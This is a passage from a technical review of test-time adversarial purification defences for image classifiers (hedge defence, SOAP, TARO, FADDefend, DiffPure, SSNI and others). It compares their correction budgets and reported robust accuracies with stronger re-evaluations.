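Hedge defence, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, also pushes the classifier towards confident answers, but it does not favour the current prediction. The defender searches for a correction that maximises the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all possible labels. This sum is lowest when the classes share the probability equally, so raising it favours any confident prediction. Wu and colleagues expected wrongly classified images to have stronger gradients than correctly classified ones, and the classifier's confidence in their current label to fall more easily.

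The search takes 20 PGD steps from a random start, with a correction budget of 8/255. This budget equals the attacker's bound, so the defender again relies on knowing ε. Wu and colleagues tested mainly with attacks computed on the static model and reported gains of two to four points.

The defence had no official code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on three adversarially trained networks. They computed attacks on the static model and on a shortened, five-step form of the defence, and counted an image as robust only if it survived both. With the defence, robust accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.0% on the first network, stayed at 59.2% on the second, and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on the third. If they had used only the attacks computed on the static model, robust accuracy would have appeared to rise by about three to nine points.

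AID-purifier, which Hwang, Lee and Rhee introduced in the same year, uses a second network trained to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones using the classifier's internal activations. At test time, the defender takes about ten PGD steps, within a fixed budget, to make the image look as clean as possible to the second network. The number and length of the steps vary between datasets.

The original evaluation included a defence-aware attack, but this was no more effective than the ordinary attack. Croce and colleagues used BPDA to attack the classifier and purifier together. The defended model's robust accuracy was 43.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.3% for the static model, and 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.3%. Attacking only the static model would again have made the defence appear to improve robustness on both datasets.

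SVHN was an exception. At an attack bound of 12/255, the purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, although a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. The static model was unusually weak here, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can give more than 40% on the same task.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for all four defences at an ℓ∞ attack bound of 8/255. The hedge defence figures are for the first of the three networks.

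| Defence | Correction strength | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse attack | 40 steps within 16/255 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 2 steps of 0.15 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hedge defence | 20 steps within 8/255 | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| AID-purifier | About 10 steps within a fixed budget | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |

### TARO: several noise levels, one set of settings per test

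Newer defences of this kind often use diffusion models. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) starts from a pretrained denoiser, a network that predicts the clean image from a copy with random noise added. If the added noise is weak, the prediction keeps the image's details but may also keep some of the perturbation. Stronger noise hides more of the perturbation but may lose details that identify the class. TARO combines predictions made at different noise levels. Its two-level version repeats the following steps, usually 20 times.

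1. Choose a lower and a higher noise level from a preset range.
2. Add noise at each level to a copy of the current image and denoise both copies. This gives a fine prediction u_f and a coarse prediction u_c.
3. Compute the target u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).
4. Move the current image part of the way towards the target.

With γ = 1, the target is the fine prediction, and with γ above 1, the target exaggerates the details that the fine prediction has and the coarse one lacks. TARO has no explicit correction budget, but the strength of the correction depends on γ, the noise range, the number of rounds and the size of each move, all of which the defender sets in advance.

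The best value of γ differed between norms. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with EOT, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 was highest at γ = 1.5, at 87.0%, compared with 55.8% at γ = 3. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, it was highest at γ = 2, at 72.9%. Wesego and Rooshenas then added a loss term that penalises disagreement between the two predictions, which raised ℓ2 accuracy at γ = 1.5 from 69.3% to 89.1%.

In their main comparison, they used γ = 1.4 for both norms but added the extra term only for ℓ2 attacks, which assumes that the defender knows the norm. However, γ = 1.5 with the extra term also gave 87.8% under the ℓ∞ attack. A single setting did well in both norms, at least at these two bounds, so the defender may not need to know the norm.

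Choosing settings by the attacker's algorithm is harder to justify. For CIFAR-10, Wesego and Rooshenas started the noise range at 0.25 when they tested against PGD and at 0.5 against BPDA. Clean accuracy was 93.4% in the first test and 90.6% in the second. Clean images contain no attack, so this difference shows that the two tests measured differently tuned defences. In deployment, a defender has to choose one setting before knowing which algorithm the attacker will use.

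The reported robustness also depends on how the attacker computes gradients. The two-level version scored 88.3% in the main PGD test, where the attack approximated the gradient through the purification with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack on 128 images with gradients through the whole optimisation, robust accuracy was 71.1%, with a sampling error of about ±8 points. TARO still provides a large improvement over its own static model, which had no adversarial training and got every attacked image wrong. None of the four earlier defences provided a large improvement over its static model on CIFAR-10.

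A variant of TARO did better under the stricter test, scoring 87.5%. It adds a second network, trained on examples of attacks, that has learned what adversarial perturbations typically look like, so it assumes that future perturbations will resemble those examples. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that the best correction strength can depend on the threat model, and suggest future work on choosing it automatically.

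### Low-entropy rectification: a partial adjustment to the input

Ma and colleagues let part of the correction depend on the input. They observe that networks often misclassify attacked images with high confidence, or low prediction entropy, and that attacks causing a higher classification loss tend to leave lower entropy. Their method, REAL, adds two stages to an existing purifier. The first stage lowers the purifier's auxiliary loss while raising the prediction entropy, which pulls the image back towards the decision boundary. The second stage lowers both the loss and the entropy, so that the image ends with a confident label.

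The weight on entropy depends on the input. If V is the entropy of the current prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weights are

first stage: 0.25(1 − V)²  second stage: 0.25V²

An image with V = 0.1 receives a first-stage weight of about 0.20, and one with V = 0.8 receives 0.01. Ma and colleagues describe this as adjusting to the strength of the attack, but entropy measures the network's confidence, which can also be high for a clean image. To protect clean images, they add a check that leaves an image unchanged if both its auxiliary loss and its entropy are low. They omit this check for some auxiliary tasks.

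The weights change the direction of the correction more than its size. Every step moves pixel values by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, so a larger entropy weight can change only which way a value moves. Ma and colleagues set the step length separately for each dataset, with longer steps where the attacker has a larger bound. They use 4/255 for CIFAR-10, where the bound is 8/255, and 0.1 for MNIST, where it is 0.3. The number of rounds varies between images, up to five, because the method stops once an image looks sufficiently clean.

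In tests on CIFAR-10, the input-dependent weights made little difference. Under the most damaging attack, they raised robust accuracy from 58.1% to 58.3% with one auxiliary task and lowered it from 31.8% to 31.5% with another. Allowing several rounds had a larger effect with the first task, raising robust accuracy from 54.4% to 58.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.8%.

Ma and colleagues also test a defence-aware attacker who tries to fool the classifier while keeping the auxiliary loss low and the entropy high. As in the experiments on the reverse attack, the combined attack became weaker when the attacker put too much effort into the added goals. A BPDA attack on the whole procedure was far more damaging. With only the purifier of Shi and colleagues, the smaller of two networks classified 3.6% of attacked images correctly. Ma and colleagues report an improvement of 15% from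 adding their method, but more than 80% of the attacked images were still misclassified.

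## Finding the correction size by searching on each input

A defender who does not know ε can correct the same input several times with different budgets and compare the results. The defender must compare them without the true label, and can do so using the same auxiliary loss that guides the correction.

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) came close to this idea. Its purifier uses PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value from the values before it and so gives the whole image a probability. The purifier goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within the correction budget. Song and colleagues note that too large a budget would turn every image into the same most probable image. They suggested a large budget for improbable images and a small one for probable images, but built only a switch that left sufficiently probable images alone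 and gave all others the same budget, which was 16 levels for CIFAR-10. They set the switch's threshold with knowledge of the possible attacks. On one adversarially trained network, the switch raised clean accuracy from 88% to 90% and hardly changed robust accuracy.

The purifier of Shi and colleagues, which they call SOAP (self-supervised online adversarial purification), does choose among many budgets for each image.

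### One network trained for two tasks

SOAP's network has an encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector, and two parts that both use this vector. One part predicts the label and the other performs an auxiliary task that needs no label. The trainer chooses the weights of all three to solve

minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + αA(x) ]

where A is the auxiliary loss and α sets how much it counts. Mao and colleagues added their auxiliary network to a finished classifier. In SOAP the two tasks share an encoder from the start, and Shi and colleagues expect that a perturbation large enough in its effect on the features to cause a wrong label will also raise the auxiliary loss.

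They tried three auxiliary tasks:

- **Data reconstruction.** A decoder network rebuilds the image from its features, and A is the squared distance between the image and the reconstruction. They used this task only for MNIST, because photographs are harder to reconstruct.
- **Rotation prediction.** The network receives four copies of the image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and predicts how far each has been turned. This does not suit digits, since a 0 looks much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9.
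- **Label consistency.** The network classifies two altered versions of the image, and A is the squared distance between the two sets of class scores. This needs no extra network. At test time, one version is the received image itself, so that the correction reaches every pixel, and the other is a flipped and cropped copy.

The trainer also adds random noise to the training images. For CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels, which is three times the usual attack bound.

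Training this way lowers accuracy on clean images even before any purification. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common image network, classified 90.54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The same architecture reached 86.36% when trained with label consistency and 73.64% with rotation prediction.

### The correction at a given budget

Let x′ be the received image and ε_pfy the correction budget. Starting from r = 0, the defender repeats

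r ← r − γ · sign(∇ᵣ A(x′ + r))

and after each step returns any value of r that exceeds ε_pfy to the limit. The minus sign makes this a descent on the auxiliary loss. (The algorithm in the paper has the minus sign, but one of the paper's equations has a plus, which would raise the loss.) For CIFAR-10 the defender takes five steps of four levels each, so no correction can exceed 20 levels, however large the budget. For MNIST the five steps have length 0.1.

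Shi and colleagues found that a few long steps worked better than many short ones. With short steps, the image could get stuck at a local minimum of the auxiliary loss close to where it started. Long steps are less precise and leave some noise behind, but the network has learned to classify noisy images.

### A sweep of budgets on one input

The two-dimensional example, in which an attacker with ε = 0.1 moved the clean input (0.3, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.5), shows how the search arrives at an estimate. Suppose, as before, that natural positive inputs are multiples of (0.3, 0.4). An auxiliary loss that is zero for all of them is

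A(x) = |x₂ − 4x₁/3|

The defender tries eleven budgets between 0 and 0.2, the same number Croce and colleagues used when they re-evaluated SOAP. For each budget, the descent raises x₁ and lowers x₂ until the loss reaches zero or the correction reaches the budget. The steps here are very short to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Budget | Corrected input | Auxiliary loss | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
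| 0 | (0.20, 0.50) | 0.233 | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | (0.22, 0.48) | 0.187 | −0.04 |
| 0.04 | (0.24, 0.46) | 0.140 | 0.02 |
| 0.06 | (0.26, 0.44) | 0.093 | 0.08 |
| 0.08 | (0.28, 0.42) | 0.047 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | (0.30, 0.40) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | (0.30, 0.40) | 0 | 0.20 |

The loss falls steadily until the budget reaches 0.1 and then stays at zero. SOAP takes the smallest budget that minimises the loss, here 0.1, and classifies the input after correcting it with that budget.

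The estimate equals ε only because the attacker used the whole allowance. If the attacker had stopped at (0.23, 0.47), a correction of 0.07 would have brought the loss to zero, and the defender would have chosen 0.08, the next budget on the list. The sweep measures how far the received input lies from inputs with a low auxiliary loss. In favourable cases, this distance is the perturbation size.

The sweep also cannot distinguish an attacked input from a natural one with the same values. If natural negative inputs occurred at (0.2, 0.5), a good auxiliary loss would be zero there, and the defender would choose a budget of zero for both natural and attacked inputs at that point.

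### Where the elbow lies

Shi and colleagues plotted the average auxiliary loss of PGD-attacked images against the correction budget for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each case the loss fell and then levelled off, with the elbow of the curve slightly above the true ε. This is the main evidence that a defender can estimate the attack bound from the auxiliary loss.

The estimate would not exceed ε if the clean image had the lowest loss within reach and the descent always found it. A budget equal to the perturbation size, which is at most ε, is always enough to return to the clean image, and under these conditions a larger budget could not lower the loss further. An elbow above ε therefore means that the descent does not find the shortest way back, or that it can push the loss below the clean image's value. Gaps between the budgets on the list can also raise the estimate slightly.

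The plots give only limited support for the estimate. PGD usually produces perturbations of size ε, so the plots cannot show whether the elbow follows the attack bound or the perturbation size. They also average over many images, while a defender has to choose from the curve for a single image, which may be much less regular. Suppose the loss for one image is 0.70 at budgets of 10 and 12 levels and 0.69 at 18. The elbow is at 10, but the smallest budget with the lowest loss is 18.

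The position of the elbow also depends on the loss. With rotation prediction, the ordinary classification loss gave estimates that were too low. Shi and colleagues kept that loss for training but replaced it at test time with a squared error, which makes the task harder, and robust accuracy improved. They knew the estimates were too low only because they had run the attacks and knew ε. In practice, a defender would have to assume that a loss chosen on known attacks also gives a suitable elbow on unknown ones.

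A budget slightly above the attack bound worked better than one that matched it exactly. The extra correction adds some noise, but the network was trained on stronger noise. Song and colleagues also set their fixed budget above the attack bound, at a value that still kept clean accuracy high.

### Results with the searched budget

Shi and colleagues compared three ways of setting the budget on the same trained network. With a budget of zero, the network runs without purification. The searched budget comes from the sweep. The oracle budget is the one that gives the best result for each image, chosen using the true label. They computed the attacks on the static model. The ResNet-18 rows are for CIFAR-10, with a PGD ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and the last three rows are for a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a bound of 0.3.

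| Network and auxiliary task | Attack | Zero budget | Searched budget | Oracle choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, label consistency | None | 86.36% | 84.07% | 94.06% |
| | PGD | 0.15% | 51.42% | 62.29% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.00% | 73.95% | 86.94% |
| ResNet-18, rotation prediction | None | 73.64% | 71.97% | 87.57% |
| | PGD | 0.47% | 38.53% | 39.40% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.00% | 68.22% | 79.80% |
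| MNIST network, reconstruction | None | 99.04% | 98.94% | 99.42% |
| | PGD | 27.54% | 84.92% | 86.62% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0.35% | 74.61% | 98.44% |

Purification with label consistency raised robust accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 51.42%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 42.11% in the same test, with lower clean accuracy (74.23%). PixelDefend on a normally trained ResNet-18 reached 29.89%.

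Clean accuracy fell from 86.36% to 84.07%, so the sweep must have chosen budgets above zero for some clean images. A perfect estimator of the perturbation size would have chosen zero for all of them and left the accuracy unchanged. The loss was larger in one test on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy of a wider network with label consistency fell from 74.04% to 61.01%. The same wider architecture with rotation prediction gained about two points on clean CIFAR-10 images, which means the purifier changed some of those images too.

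The Carlini–Wagner attack here had an ℓ2 bound of 2 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for MNIST, while the purifier limits its correction in the ℓ∞ norm. The chosen budget cannot be an estimate of the attack bound because the norms differ, but purification still worked well. Shi and colleagues accordingly describe the budget as a limit on the correction, not as prior knowledge of the attack, which is a weaker claim than saying that the elbow identifies ε.

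These results don include a fixed budget above zero, such as 8 or 10 levels for every CIFAR-10 image. The rise from 0.15% to 51.42% therefore combines the effects of purifying the images and choosing a budget for each, and the second effect could be small. Lin and colleagues compared fixed noise levels with levels estimated from the input, using a diffusion purifier in front of their shopping agent. Robust accuracy was 75.0% with a fixed level and 56.7% with estimated levels, and accuracy on clean pages was equal.

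### What the oracle choice measures

The oracle choice reached 62.29% under PGD with label consistency, about 11 points above the searched budget. A defender who knew ε would not necessarily gain those 11 points, because the oracle selects a budget by checking whether the resulting label is correct, and that budget need not be related to the attack. In the two-dimensional sweep, every budget from 0.04 to 0.2 gives the right label, although ε is 0.1.

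Clean images have a perturbation size of zero, so a defender who knew it would make no correction and get 86.36% accuracy. The oracle choice gives 94.06%, higher even than the ordinarily trained network's 90.54%, because it tries several correction sizes on each image and counts the best result. The gain comes from images that the network gets wrong when they are unchanged but happens to get right after a correction of some size.

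Repeated attempts can have a large effect. If each of k budgets gave the right label with probability p, independently of the others, the oracle would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1 and eleven budgets, this is 69%. The real gain from repeated attempts is much smaller because corrections of similar size usually give the same label, but the results on clean images show that it is not negligible. The oracle choice gives an upper limit, probably a loose one, on what choosing the budget per image could achieve.

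The limit is still informative where it is low. With rotation prediction, the oracle choice improves on the searched budget by less than one point under PGD. Estimating the budget better could not have helped much there, because for about 60% of the attacked images no budget on the list gave the right label. Under Carlini–Wagner the gap is 12 points, and on the MNIST network it is 24. Carlini–Wagner leaves an image just past the decision boundary, where many small changes can move it back across.

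Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, make the comparison with a fixed strength that the experiments on SOAP lack. They used PGD to attack an undefended network for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, on 39,156 images that the network had classified correctly. They then smoothed the attacked images with anisotropic diffusion, a filter that blurs an image gradually while preserving strong edges. More iterations of the filter give stronger smoothing, and accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of iterations increased.

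Tang and colleagues compared using the same number of iterations for the whole dataset with using the smallest number that gave the right label for each image, up to 30.

| Attack bound (ℓ∞) | Same number for every image | Oracle choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| 0.05 | 55.5% | 70.1% |

The fixed strength was a generous baseline because it was tuned on the attacked images themselves. Choosing the strength separately for each image could therefore add up to 11 points at the smaller bound and 15 at the larger, though some of that gain comes from chance because the oracle gets 30 attempts.

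Within each row of the table, the attack bound was the same for every image, and under PGD the perturbations would have been nearly the same size. The images still needed different amounts of smoothing, so something other than perturbation size must account for this, such as the amount of fine detail in a picture or its distance from the decision boundary. Even a defender who knew ε exactly would not know the best number of iterations for a given image.

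Tang and colleagues did not design a rule for stopping at the right iteration, leaving that to future work. They also warn that smoothing helps only if attacked images are noisier than clean ones, which may not hold for more advanced attacks. They did not test against attackers who took the smoothing into account.

### An attacker who also lowers the auxiliary loss

Shi and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the auxiliary task and maximises L(f(x + δ), y) − βA(x + δ) within the attack bound. Mao and colleagues later tested their own reverse attack against the same objective, writing λ for β. When β is positive, the attacker hopes to leave the purifier little to correct. The sweep's curve would then be flat from the start, and the estimate would be close to zero. When β is negative, the attacker raises both losses.

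Neither version did better than the ordinary attack. As β rose above zero, accuracy after purification increased for reconstruction and label consistency, and stayed about the same for rotation prediction. Negative values of β also weakened the attack. Shi and colleagues suggest that the added term interferes with the gradient of the classification loss. They conclude that knowing about the defence gives the attacker no straightforward advantage.

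The objection to Mao and colleagues' test applies here too, because the combined objective does not include the correction itself.

### Attacking the whole procedure

PixelDefend, an earlier purification defence, proved much less robust than first reported. Song and colleagues tried to attack their purifier and classifier together, but the gradients vanished when propagated back through the long purification process, and attacking 100 images took about ten hours. They took this as evidence that such attacks were hard to find. They reported 46% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at a bound of eight levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by using BPDA to avoid differentiating through the purifier.

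In SOAP's published results, the ResNet-18 with label consistency scored 51.02% under FGSM and 51.42% under 20-step PGD, so the single-step attack was slightly more damaging. More steps should normally make an attack stronger, and Croce and colleagues treat the reverse as a sign that an evaluation has not found the worst perturbations. Here the extra steps improved the attack on the static model, which was not the system being tested.

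Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, on which its clean accuracy was 83.7%. They ran the purification on each candidate image, averaged the gradients from the intermediate images, and used BPDA to apply the result to the candidate. Robust accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 0.0% for the static model, so purification helped a little, but far less than adversarial training would have. Ma and colleagues reported a similar 3.6% for SOAP's purifier under a BPDA attack.

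The defence was also the slowest of the nine that Croce and colleagues examined. Shi and colleagues had called the extra computation at test time practically negligible for a single image. Croce and colleagues counted 5 × 11 × 2 forward and backward passes through the network, plus one more to classify the result, and measured an inference time 518 times that of the static model. Most of this time goes to the estimate, since purification with a single fixed budget would need about one eleventh as many passes.

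The 3.7% accuracy shows that lowering the auxiliary loss does not reliably restore the right label once the attacker has allowed for the correction. This accuracy does not measure how well the sweep estimated the attack bound, and Croce and colleagues do not report which budgets the defence chose under their attack. The budgets may have stayed close to eight levels while the correction lowered the auxiliary loss by moving images in the wrong direction. Or the attack may have moved the elbow, so that the defence chose a poor budget for images that another budget would have repaired.

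Measuring accuracy with the oracle choice of budget under the same attack would help to distinguish these explanations. If that accuracy were also close to zero, no method of choosing the budget could make this purifier work against the attack. If it were much higher, more of the failure would be due to the budget estimate, although some of the difference could come from corrections that reach the right label by luck. However, an attacker could also target the oracle choice by searching for a perturbation that leaves the label wrong at all eleven budgets, in which case the sweep's selection would make no difference.

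## Measuring how disturbed an input is and setting the treatment by it

SOAP is slow mainly because it purifies each input at eleven budgets before choosing one. A defender can avoid most of that work by measuring the received input once and using the result to set the treatment. The measurement only has to rank inputs roughly by how much correction they need, so it doesn't have to be in units of ε. The defender can calibrate it beforehand on attacks of known size.

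### A noise estimate that chooses between two treatments

JPEG compression removes much of a small perturbation because it discards fine detail. A larger perturbation also alters the coarser structure, which JPEG keeps. Compressing harder does not help much, because the image then loses details that the classifier needs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their defence, FADDefend, to give a stronger treatment only to heavily perturbed images, which required a way to recognise these images without the originals.

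They used an algorithm that Liu, Tanaka and Okutomi published in 2013 for estimating the noise in a photograph.

1. Cut the image into small patches and measure the texture of each from its brightness gradients.
2. Keep the patches with little texture, such as sky or a plain wall.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these patches vary most and least. A smooth patch has almost no variation of its own in the least variable direction, so the variance that remains there is mostly noise.
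4. Use this estimate to select the smooth patches again, and repeat until the result is stable.

The result is roughly the typical size of the noise at a pixel (the root of the mean squared change), while an ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any pixel. An FGSM perturbation with ε at eight levels moves almost every value by eight levels, so its typical size is also about eight. Another perturbation within the same bound might move one value in sixteen by eight levels and leave the rest unchanged, which gives a typical size of only two.

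Zhu and colleagues used an estimate of 2.13 as the threshold between mild and strong treatment. They measured accuracy on defended images at different noise levels, using 500 examples, and set the threshold where accuracy crossed 50%. They chose 50% as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

Images below the threshold receive light JPEG compression, at a quality of 95 out of 100, and a left-to-right flip. Most objects look equally natural when flipped, but a perturbation may depend on its exact position. In one example, the network classified an attacked photograph of a bus as a bike, then classified it correctly after the flip. Zhu and colleagues note that flipping is unsuitable for images of numbers.

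Images above the threshold first go through a reconstruction known as a deep image prior. The defender takes an untrained network g with random weights θ, gives it a fixed input of random noise z, and adjusts the weights to solve

minimise ‖g_θ(z) − x′‖² over θ

The network reproduces the main outlines first and the fine detail, including the perturbation, later. The defender stops after 400 iterations, when the outlines are in place but much of the perturbation is still missing, and then applies the same compression and flip. The method needs no training data. It treats every image, whereas the earlier audio defence purifies only the recordings that a detector flags.

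### FADDefend against JPEG compression

Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on 8,850 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-152 network that classified all of them correctly before attack and none correctly afterwards. The comparison method is a version of JPEG compression adapted to neural networks. BIM is PGD without the random start, and MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum added. The columns give accuracy at four ℓ∞ bounds, which are measured in pixel levels.

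| Attack | Defence | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | JPEG | 47% | 45% | 24% | 13% |
| | FADDefend | 62% | 55% | 43% | 32% |
| MI-FGSM | JPEG | 74% | 64% | 40% | 14% |
| | FADDefend | 81% | 75% | 60% | 44% |
| PGD | JPEG | 59% | 64% | 50% | 37% |
| | FADDefend | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| BIM | JPEG | 56% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| | FADDefend | 68% | 78% | 70% | 84% |

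FADDefend did better in all sixteen comparisons. Its lead was largest at 16 levels under every attack, though under FGSM it was equally large at 8. It was 94% accurate on clean images, compared with 86% for JPEG.

However, FADDefend's accuracy under BIM rose from 68% to 84% as the bound ε grew from two levels to sixteen. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because an attacker with the larger bound may use any perturbation that the smaller bound allows, so the attack was far from the worst possible. Zhu and colleagues computed every perturbation on the ResNet-152 without the defence in place, and in a second test they used such perturbations against a different network. They mention BPDA but did not attack with it.

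The experiments also do not establish how much the noise estimate helps. Zhu and colleagues show that FADDefend beats giving every image the mild treatment, but they do not show that it beats giving every image the strong one. The nearest comparison is with DIPDefend, an earlier method that reconstructs every image in a similar way. In the second test the two were about equally accurate, with 61% for FADDefend and 65% for DIPDefend under PGD at eight levels. FADDefend took 13.6 seconds and DIPDefend took 31.0, so the estimate at least saves time.

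An attacker who knew about FADDefend could compute the perturbation on the flipped image and use BPDA for the compression. They might also confine the perturbation to fur or foliage, because the estimator uses only smooth patches. A large perturbation might then be estimated as small and receive the mild treatment. Zhu and colleagues did not test any of these attacks.

### Drowning a perturbation in noise

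FADDefend has only two treatments, but a diffusion purifier can vary its strength almost continuously. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the standard version, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to reverse a process in which noise gradually replaces an image, usually over 1,000 steps. DiffPure runs this process only up to a chosen step t*:

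x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · η

Here η is random Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result.

With the noise schedule that many such models use, α is about 0.90 after 100 steps, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 pixel levels, roughly five times an ℓ∞ bound of eight. Noise this strong hides the perturbation, and the model replaces both with detail typical of natural images. With too few steps, the perturbation still stands out from the noise and can survive. After 500 steps, the image retains only 28% of its contrast, under noise of about 122 levels, and the model may have to invent the features that identify a small image's class.

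Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, had already added noise before purification for the same reason. They argued that a perturbation must be small to escape notice, so stronger random noise can "screen out" its effect. Without added noise, their purifier withstood most attacks but not a strong one that estimated gradients through the whole purification process.

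Nie and colleagues support the choice of an intermediate t* with two theorems. One states that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, until they are the same. This favours a large t*. The other limits the ℓ2 distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With a chosen probability,

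‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ γ

where γ grows with t*, C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C₂ on how large the gradients in the diffusion model can be. The last two terms grow with t*, which favours a small one.

Neither theorem gives a value for t*. The limit on the distance is lowest at t* = 0, where there is no purification, and the term for the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is the same at every t*. The inequality therefore cannot show that noise removes a perturbation. It is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image after 100 steps, the middle term alone is more than seven times the length of the largest perturbation that an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem about distributions does not guarantee that a purified image returns to its original class.

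### A noise level for each threat model

Nie and colleagues therefore chose t* by experiment. As t* increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. They used 100 steps for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, 75 steps for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, and 150 steps for ImageNet at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two CIFAR-10 values, but its main results use the values given here.) Their explanation is that stronger perturbations need more noise to smooth them out.

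Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured the same trade-off on ImageNet in *Divide and Conquer* by attacking DiffPure with PGD and EOT at three noise levels.

| Steps of noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| 300 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 400 | 61.7% | 41.7% |

DiffPure is thus a fixed-budget defence. Nie and colleagues describe it as agnostic to the threat model. This is true of the diffusion model's training, but the defender chooses t* for an expected attack, so t* will be unsuitable if that expectation is wrong.

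The mistake may do little harm, though. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues used 125 steps against three attacks. Robust accuracy was 70.0% at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, 70.9% at an ℓ2 bound of 1, and 55.0% against an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. They also drew t* at random for each purification, from within 15 steps of 100. Robust accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 70.6% for exactly 100 steps, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Small errors in t* hardly matter on average, so an estimator can improve on a shared level only if images differ considerably in how much noise they need.

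These robust accuracies are too high because the attack computed its gradients inaccurately. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) proposed the stronger test that later work on DiffPure uses.

### The score norm as a measure of disturbance

In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue that images differ in how much noise they need for purification. In their example, the classifier labelled a picture of a dog "frog" after purification with 100 steps of noise and "dog" after 60. But they knew the right label when they chose the number of steps.

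To choose a level without the label, Sun and colleagues use the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image:

score(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x)

The score is a gradient that points in the direction in which an image's probability rises fastest. For a single value x drawn from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the score is (m − x)/s², so its magnitude is proportional to the distance between x and the mean. The distribution of natural images has no such formula, but a network can learn to approximate its score. The length of the score, called the score norm, tends to be large for improbable images.

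Yoon and colleagues had used score norms to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, and Sun and colleagues looked for a relationship between these norms and the size of the attack. They attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images at several ℓ∞ bounds up to 8/255 and found that larger bounds gave higher norms. The score norm can therefore carry information about the bound ε, at least on average. But they tested only one batch and one type of attack, and a trend in the average does not mean that the bound can be inferred from a single image's norm.

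The score also depends on the noise level given to the network, so Sun and colleagues average the score over noise levels from 0 to 20 steps and take the norm of the average. When they used a single noise level instead, DiffPure's robust accuracy was slightly lower than with a shared t*.

### From a score norm to a number of steps

Their method, SSNI, needs a rule to convert the norm into a noise level. Sun and colleagues first measured the norms of 5,000 clean images for reference. Let n be the norm of the received image, and let n_min and n_max be the smallest and largest norms among the reference images and the received image together. The linear rule is

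t(x′) = t* · (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min) + b

where t* is the noise level that Nie and colleagues had chosen for all images, and the bias b is a constant. The other rule uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

t(x′) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the mean norm of the reference images, and τ controls how gradually the curve rises. Robust accuracy was highest with τ = 20. The table shows the resulting noise levels with zero bias for the two t* values that Nie and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10.

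| Norm of the received image | Steps if t* = 100 | Steps if t* = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 below the clean mean | 27 | 20 |
| At the clean mean | 50 | 38 |
| 20 above | 73 | 55 |
| 40 above | 88 | 66 |

An image with an average norm receives half of t*, so SSNI still disturbs clean images, though less than DiffPure does. With zero bias, no image receives the full t*, so Sun and colleagues added the bias to let strongly attacked images receive more. In one CIFAR-10 test, raising the bias from 0 to 30 increased robust accuracy from 55.3% to 59.2% but reduced clean accuracy from 94.3% to 93.0%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was highest at a bias of 50 and lower at 0 and 150. The bias is therefore another constant that the defender has to tune against known attacks.

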